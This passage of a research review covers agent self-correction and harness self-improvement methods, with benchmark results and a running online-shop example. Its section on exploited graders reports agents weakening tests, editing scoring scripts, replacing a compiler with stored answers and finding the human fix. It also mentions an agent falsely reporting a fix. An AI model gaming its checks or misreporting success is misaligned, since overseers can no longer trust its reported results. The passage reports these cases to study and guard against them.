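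In SRPO, a mistaken reflection can train the model in the wrong direction. The outcome informs the reflection, but the training signal in the final step depends only on the rescoring. GPT-4 rated 67% of a sample of reflections as useful. Of the unsuccessful reflections, 42% gave generic advice and 35% misdiagnosed the failure.

The agent in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *RetroAgent* (2026) learns directly from task outcomes as well as from reflection. After each attempt, it estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. It earns extra reward if its estimated progress exceeds its best average success rate on that task so far, so a promising failed attempt can still earn reward. During training, it uses stored lessons in half of its attempts.

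An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 82.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. About half of this gain came from discounting later rewards, a change unrelated to reflection that raised the ordinary method's score to 74.7% on its own. Without its stored lessons, the agent still reached 77.1%, so it had absorbed most of what it learned into its weights. Given three attempts at each task, it solved 99.0% of them at least once, only slightly more than the 97.1% for ordinary training without discounting.

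Zhang and colleagues also trained the reflections, by rewarding correct predictions of success or failure. The predictions' accuracy held up and later rose, whereas without this training it fell as the agent improved. However, the formula multiplies the reward for a correct prediction by the reward for the task. If failed attempts earn nothing, the agent gains nothing from recognising a failure and could do well by always predicting success. The accuracy results are therefore weak evidence that it learned to spot its own failures.

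### Training after each mistake

Self-Direction, the method in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, trains the agent while it is in use. After a failure, the agent reads its trajectory and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. The system uses them to train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the unchanged model. Each adapter has about 0.02% as many trainable weights as the model, and training takes about a minute and a half on one H200 GPU, not counting the time to write the examples. The agent retries with the adapter and, if that fails, makes a last attempt without it. If the agent later fails a similar task, the system can load the stored adapter instead of training a new one.

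Self-Direction raised success on GAIA from 38.8% to 55.8%, a gain of 17.0 points. Plain retrying, which counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, gained 10.9 points, so the adapters added about 6 points beyond that, or ten tasks. Self-Direction also raised success by 13.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 8.9 points on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office and business tasks.

The stronger evidence for lasting learning comes from giving the agent the same tasks repeatedly. With Self-Direction, the agent solved 18.9% of 185 previously failed tasks on all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% with plain retrying. Both methods allowed up to two runs per encounter. Self-Direction did better partly because it repaired more tasks and partly because its repairs lasted longer.

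The adapters also helped with some new tasks. With 28 adapters trained on failed Level 1 tasks from GAIA, the agent's success rate on 86 harder tasks rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, whereas two attempts without an adapter reached only 43%. A mismatched adapter made the agent worse than the original model, so choosing the right one matters.

### Which signals are available in practice?

All these methods need some external evidence of success or failure.

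| Method | Signal it needs | When | Availability outside a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Correct answers or tests | Training | Common in maths and code, rarer in open-ended work |
| Agent-Reflex | Verifiers for simulated tasks | Training | Developers can build them for services they can simulate |
| SRPO | Outcome of each attempt | Training | Available if a test or environment can report it |
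| RetroAgent | Task success or failure | Training | Available if a test or environment can report it |
| Self-Direction | Notice that an attempt failed | During use | Tests or users can provide it; the agent's own judgement is less reliable |

The first four methods need the signal only during training, so a developer can then use the model where no verifier exists. Whether the gains carry over depends on how closely the training tasks resemble the real ones. Self-Direction learns from the user's actual tasks, but a false report of success would not trigger it. If the shop's agent reports that it has fixed the double charge when it hasn't, the system won't train an adapter until a test or a customer reveals the error.

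### Models that recheck before they answer

Reasoning models already do some of this work internally. They write out long reasoning before answering and often go back to check an earlier result. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this habit in eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of maths problems. They marked each point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, then checked whether further reasoning changed it.

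More than 90% of the rechecks models made after their first answer left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra reasoning used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how useful rechecking is, because most rechecks follow an answer that is already right. A separate experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a better estimate. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer therefore fixed a net 3.8 of the 19.1 percentage points that were wrong, or about one wrong answer in five. It fixed about half on the easy problems in MATH500 and about one in six on the hard ones in AIME 2025. These are rough estimates, since a small model had to detect the first answer.

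Training seems to improve a model's first answer much more than its rechecking. Reinforcement learning raised one 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points, but raised the gain from rechecking by only 0.1. Two other models trained to imitate reasoning with more successful corrections didn't get better at correcting themselves. This is consistent with SCoRe needing a bonus to reward revision.

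Later studies looked at checks of intermediate steps. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that about 85% to 95% of these checks only confirmed the earlier result. Skipping checks that had rarely been useful in similar situations cut token use by up to 20.3% with little effect on accuracy. However, in *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that when models explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right than the original. These models checked intermediate steps about three times as often as final answers.

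An external loop can still help a model that reasons in this way. Liu and colleagues let their trained model refine its answers to 30 problems from AIME 2024, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.5% after three rounds, a gain of fewer than two problems. They report no comparison with voting or fresh attempts using the same amount of compute. Prompted revision also tends to help stronger models less.

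An external loop is much easier to justify when it brings new information. On LongCLI-Bench, test feedback helped agents far more than extra attempts did. More internal rechecking couldn't have replaced those test results. It is unclear how much a written critique adds without test results, because these studies of rechecking used mostly short maths and science problems and open models released by 2025. A better test would compare longer reasoning, a fresh attempt and an external critique on tasks with hundreds of steps, giving a current model the same number of tokens for each.

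## Can an agent system improve itself from its benchmark results?

An agent system can often improve itself by analyzing its own benchmark runs, especially if it starts with a very simple harness. The gains tend to be smaller on new tasks, and many repairs break something that used to work. In this approach, called benchmark-driven introspection, the system changes its prompts, stored rules or harness code but not the model's weights, so a developer can read each change and undo it.

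### The four-stage cycle

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe a cycle with four stages:

1. The system runs the current harness on a set of development tasks and looks for faults that recur across the trajectories.
2. An optimizer, usually a coding agent, proposes a change to the prompts or the harness code. It can run on the same model as the agent or on a stronger one.
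3. The system validates the change on other tasks.
4. It keeps the change or discards it, then starts again.

The aim is to find the harness h that solves

maximise E[R(τ)], subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1

Here τ is a trajectory produced with h, and E is the average over tasks and runs. R is 1 if a verifier confirms success and 0 otherwise, C is the number of tokens used, and B is the token budget. G is 1 if the changed code actually runs and the new harness does no worse than the starting harness, h₀, on a validation set. The system should succeed as often as possible without exceeding its token budget or doing worse than h₀ on the validation set.

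Suppose the online shop's developers run their agent on 30 old bugs and it fails to fix 12. In seven of the failed runs, the agent edits the code and stops before running the tests. The trajectories show a common cause. The agent writes that it will run the tests next, but its message contains no tool request, and the harness treats any such message as the end of the task. The optimizer adds a check that runs whenever the agent tries to stop:

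```python
def before_stop(run):
    if run.last_test_step < run.last_edit_step:
        return "You changed the code after the last test. Run the tests."
    return None
```

If the function returns a message, the harness passes it to the agent and continues the loop. The developers try the new harness on 20 other bugs. It fixes 13, including all 11 that the old harness fixed, and uses 5% more tokens. The two extra fixes could be chance, but in both runs the check fired, the tests failed, and the agent repaired its patch, so the developers keep the change. If the agent had got stuck on a project whose tests can't run, they would have discarded the check or added an exception. They still need a third set of bugs to measure the final gain, because they used the 20 to decide what to keep.

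### Harness faults and model limits

Changing the harness is worth trying only if the harness contributes to the failure. Shah and Kathrotia suggest comparing what the model intended with what happened. The harness is at fault if the agent's reasoning correctly identifies the payment server as the cause but the edit tool rejects its patch because of a formatting rule, or if the harness deletes an important instruction while shortening the context. If every tool works and the agent sees all the evidence but still names the browser as the cause on every attempt, the failure probably comes from the model's own limits, and the optimizer should leave the harness alone.

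This rule is useful but can miss faults. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* that Qwen3-8B got wrong in all 128 attempts. The harness had repeated the original question as its second search query and so never found the right page, but because the tools had worked, the failure looked like a limit of the model. An optimized harness searched for the person named in the first results, and the model then answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts.

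An optimizer that reflects on one failed run can be misled, because the run may have failed by accident. If the test runner times out once, the optimizer may add a rule against using it. An accident that affects 5% of runs will affect every one of three given runs only about once in 8,000 times, so a fault that appears in several runs is much more likely to have a lasting cause. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task also helps. BenchTrace showed that models are poor at diagnosing single failures, which is another reason to look for patterns.

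### Prompts, harness code and the agent's own code

GEPA, which edits prompts, and Meta-Harness, which edits the harness code, are two of the best-known systems of this kind. In October 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues tested both in *Trace-to-Architecture* on simulated household tasks, science experiments and apps. Their own method used Claude Opus 5 as the optimizer. The table shows average scores on the test tasks.

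| Agent's model | Minimal prompt | GEPA | Meta-Harness | Trace-to-Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.7 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.0 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.8 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 69.2 |

All three methods did much better than the minimal prompt. With two of the models, editing prompts worked about as well as editing code, so a developer might reasonably try prompts first. Trace-to-Architecture did best overall, but its researchers also adapted and ran the competing methods. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, its lead came almost entirely from the science experiments. The team evaluated each finished harness three times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if the search for a harness were repeated.

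*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt optimizer that runs the current prompts on a few tasks. A model then reads the trajectories, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as error messages, and rewrites one prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, the optimizer tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool. To choose which version to edit next, it samples from those with the best score on at least one validation task. This preserves prompts that are good at something unusual. Sampling this way gained 12.4 points across four benchmarks, compared with 6.1 for always editing the version with the best average score.

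In one case, the original prompt told the model only to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version added that the query should look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. This instruction addresses the same fault that Kim and colleagues later found in the *Blow Out* question.

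Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average held-out score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2% and that of Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9% with Qwen3 8B, although it used 24,000 runs to GEPA's average of about 3,900. It beat GEPA on competition maths, by 38% to 32%. GEPA's gains were largest where the model had to search for documents. The benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so they provide little evidence about how GEPA would perform on tasks with hundreds of steps.

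In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimizer and let it search the code, scores and raw trajectories of every harness tried so far. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files before each round of proposals.

The team used text classification, with GPT-OSS-120B as the classifier, to test whether the raw trajectories were necessary. With trajectories, the median harness proposed during the search scored 50.0% and the best scored 56.7%. With only the code and scores, the median was 34.6% and the best was 41.3%. Adding model-written summaries to the code and scores hardly changed the median (34.9%) and lowered the best score to 38.7%. This is strong evidence that trajectories helped on these tasks, though more detailed summaries might have done better.

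An example from the search on Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how the records can help. Two early proposals each combined a code repair with a rewritten prompt, and both lowered the score. The optimizer identified the prompt changes as common to both, tested the code repairs separately, and later moved to a safer addition that produced the best harness of the search. It would have been much harder to suspect the prompt from the two low scores alone.

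The final harness solved 76.4% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the best starting harness. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 37.6% and 33.7%. These results are weak evidence of improvement on other terminal work, because the gains were less than two tasks with Opus and between three and four with Haiku, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test.

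In the third system, the agent edits its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new agent, then stores it in an archive if it can still edit code. Weaker agents remain in the archive because a feature that doesn't help at first may become useful later. Two of the final agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

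After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The new features included a tool for editing part of a file and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. Some of the gain therefore comes from using more computation on each task.

A separate search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, shows how selection can exaggerate a gain. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the original agent scored 14.2%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development, and this is the best evidence that the improvements were general. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

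### Small changes compared with a full rewrite

Shah and Kathrotia tested their own recommendations in November 2026 on 60 bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, proposed the changes. They used 12 bugs for development, 8 for validation and 40 for the final test, half of which came from a second software project. They then ran each finished harness on Gemini 4 Argon without further changes.

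| Harness | Solved, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task | Solved, Gemini 4 Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 | 140,400 |
| Original, best of three attempts | 2 of 40 | 237,600 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Written rules added | 1 of 40 | 60,500 | 6 of 40 | 143,900 |
| All code rewritten at once | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 | 284,700 |
| One part changed at a time, with validation | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 | 64,800 |

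The cautious method made three lasting changes. It shortened old tool output, let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, and blocked the agent from stopping until its code compiled and a test run had succeeded. The method rejected a fourth change, which raised the turn limit from 12 to 18, because with it the agent solved fewer validation tasks and exceeded the token budget.

The written rules were much less effective than code. The first rule told the agent not to stop with an empty or untested change, but the number of runs that ended that way on the second project rose from three to six out of 20. That number fell to zero once the harness enforced the requirement in code.

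According to the paper's abstract, cautious changes beat a full rewrite across models. But the cautious method solved more bugs only with Gemini 4 Argon, and its lead of three bugs could easily be chance. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rewrite solved one more. The difference in token use is much clearer. The cautious method used about a tenth of the rewrite's tokens with one model and less than a quarter with the other. However, it had a token limit and 100 development runs, while the rewrite had no limit and only 24 runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing one part at a time saved the tokens.

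The original harness was also basic, with 142 lines of code and no way to shorten old output. Developers who already use a mature harness will probably see smaller gains.

### Gains on new tasks

An optimizer that sees the same tasks repeatedly may find tricks that work only on those tasks. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues measured this in October 2026 in five areas, including software, maths and web research. The table compares Meta-Harness with RuHarness, the team's own method.

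| Agent's model | Harness | Development tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Original | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Meta-Harness | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | RuHarness | 62.4% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Original | 33.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Meta-Harness | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | RuHarness | 43.3% | 38.0% |

With Qwen, Meta-Harness gained 6.1 points on the development tasks but only 2.3 on held-out ones. With GLM, it gained almost the same on both, so it doesn't always overfit. RuHarness gained more on held-out tasks than on the tasks it learned from, which is unusual and may be partly luck. In software engineering with Qwen, RuHarness led the next best method by two tasks out of 36.

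Many benchmark results can't reveal overfitting. PILOT's self-improvement runs, for instance, had no held-out tasks. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) refined their agents' instructions without seeing any grades and checked the edits by hand, which reduces the risk of overfitting. But their 93.3% score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes tasks the system had practised on.

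Even a real gain on new tasks may mean only that the agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Kim and colleagues tested this by running each harness many times on the same tasks. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from the facts of a case, optimizing the harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's one-attempt accuracy by 25 points. But when a case counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was right, the gain was 3 points. With the new harness, the model solved seven cases it had never solved with the old one, but failed four it had previously solved.

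The gain on a single attempt still matters to users, who usually can't tell which of 64 answers is right. The distinction matters more for a system that learns from its own successes, because it needs to solve new kinds of task to keep improving.

The results were better where an agent could gather information. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts with the original harness, and 88.9% to 92.1% with the optimized ones. Telling the model to reason for longer also reached 92.1%. A developer should try a higher reasoning setting or a stronger model before running a long search for a better harness.

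### Matched development budgets

The cost of the search makes fair comparisons difficult. Shah and Kathrotia recommend comparing an improved harness with the original given extra attempts, with the same total budget for both. Their best-of-three test matched only the cost of running the agent and left out the development runs.

Lee and colleagues allowed each method the same number of harness evaluations. But one evaluation in Meta-Harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records for the optimizer to search, compared with about 8,000 in GEPA, so equal numbers of evaluations don't mean equal compute. *HERO* (2026), a paper on a method for improving programs and prompts, tested Meta-Harness with a fixed budget of task runs, which allowed 4 to 11 rounds depending on the benchmark. This controls the compute used to run the agent, but not the compute the optimizer uses to read the records.

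### Repairs that break something else

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the side effects of repairs. In its experiments, agents wrote new rules for themselves while they worked through three benchmarks. The agents ran on two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5). They proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244 (54%).

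Where possible, the harness tested a rule by replaying up to three failed sessions and two sessions that had gone well in some respect. It kept the rule if the original problem improved and no measured score fell by 0.05 or more on a 0-to-1 scale. Of the rules tested this way, 420 passed and 383 failed. The failures included 211 rules that fixed the original problem but made something else measurably worse, which is about a third of all the rules that fixed their original problem.

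That share could be too high, because agents vary from run to run and some of the drops may have been chance. It could also be too low, because the harness checked at most two sessions for side effects and must have missed some. The harness couldn't replay sessions on Terminal-Bench, and it rejected no rules there.

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the whole system in 16 combinations of model and task set. The average score was higher with the system in all 16, though only two of the gains were statistically significant. Total cost was 1.72 times as high with the system. The study had no version that kept every rule, so it can't show how much the testing contributed.

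Rules that each pass their own test can also lower performance when combined. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the agent went from 1.7 points ahead to 1.6 points behind as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other or distracted the model. But GPT-5.6 Terra accumulated 47 rules on the same tasks without a clear decline, so a long list isn't always harmful. Removing rules that no longer help still seems sensible.

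Trace-to-Architecture uses a similar test. Before trying a change, the optimizer names the tasks that should improve and the successful tasks that must not get worse. It must also show from the trajectories that the new code or prompt was used, since an unused change can't have caused a gain. When Wang and colleagues added their diagnosis and validation steps to Meta-Harness, its average score on the science experiments rose by 21.6 points. One weakness is that the optimizer both writes the conditions and judges whether the change has met them.

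### Outdated criteria and exploited graders

A criterion can stop being informative as the agent improves. Suppose half of the shop agent's failures involve stopping without a test. Checking whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit is then useful. Once the harness enforces this, every run passes the check, so it no longer separates good runs from bad ones. The next problem may be that the tests only click the "Pay" button and never send two requests.

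Chen and colleagues designed RuHarness to replace such criteria. After each round, it writes new ones from recent failures. A judge marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable without knowing whether the run succeeded. The system then calculates which criteria best distinguish failed runs from successful ones and uses the top ten to guide the next change. It sets aside criteria whose failures have disappeared and can restore them if the failures return.

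Wang and colleagues saw the main causes of failure change during optimization. In the science experiments, Qwen3.5-9B at first made many errors in the format of its commands. Halfway through, these errors were less common, but the agent still often followed the wrong procedure. An optimizer that kept working on command formats would have missed this larger problem.

The opposite danger is that the system changes how it is graded. A search keeps whatever scores highest, even if the score comes from a loophole. In *SpecBench*, for example, a table of stored answers replaced a working compiler. Shah and Kathrotia list other cases from the literature in which agents weakened tests, edited scoring scripts or found the human fix in the project's history. In the shop, an optimizer could satisfy the new stopping check by replacing the payment test with one that always passes.

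Telling the agent not to cheat helps somewhat, but a technical barrier is more reliable. The grader, hidden tests and logs should be in storage that neither the agent nor the optimizer can change, and the environment shouldn't contain the original fix. Shah and Kathrotia took most of these precautions in their experiment by removing the project history and grading patches outside the agent's environment.

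### Who designs the improvement process?

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argued that most self-improving agents aren't fully self-improving, because people still decide what they practise, how they learn and how to measure progress. They expect a fixed learning process to fail when the agent meets a new kind of task for which the process doesn't work, or when the agent outgrows the process, for example by getting better at solving problems but no better at judging its solutions. They propose that the agent assess and revise its own way of learning.

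One example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It chooses its own next task, and it did better this way than with a curriculum written by an expert. However, it always learns new skills in the same way. This suggests that agents can usefully take over part of their own improvement, although one game isn't enough to show that this is true in general.

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further, since each improved agent also makes the next edits. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original agent as the editor throughout, progress slowed after the early rounds, which supports Liu and van der Schaar's argument. But the benchmark and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed.

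Other systems make more of the process editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent, which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the newer Hyperagents can change the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains one model both to solve tasks and to edit its harness, so it doesn't need a stronger optimizer. Its 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants do, because the best agent today may not be the best starting point for further changes. But people chose that measure, just as they chose RuHarness's formula for ranking criteria.

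It isn't clear how much self-improvement depends on the skill of the editor proposing the changes. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which mid-sized models proposed changes about as useful as those from frontier models. If that holds more widely, an agent that gets better at coding won't necessarily get much better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent may have benefited from becoming better at editing because its tools were so limited.

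People should probably keep control of some parts of the process. A system that could rewrite its own benchmark might make the tasks easier and report steady progress. Liu and van der Schaar favour dividing the work between people and agents, with people still supervising the results.
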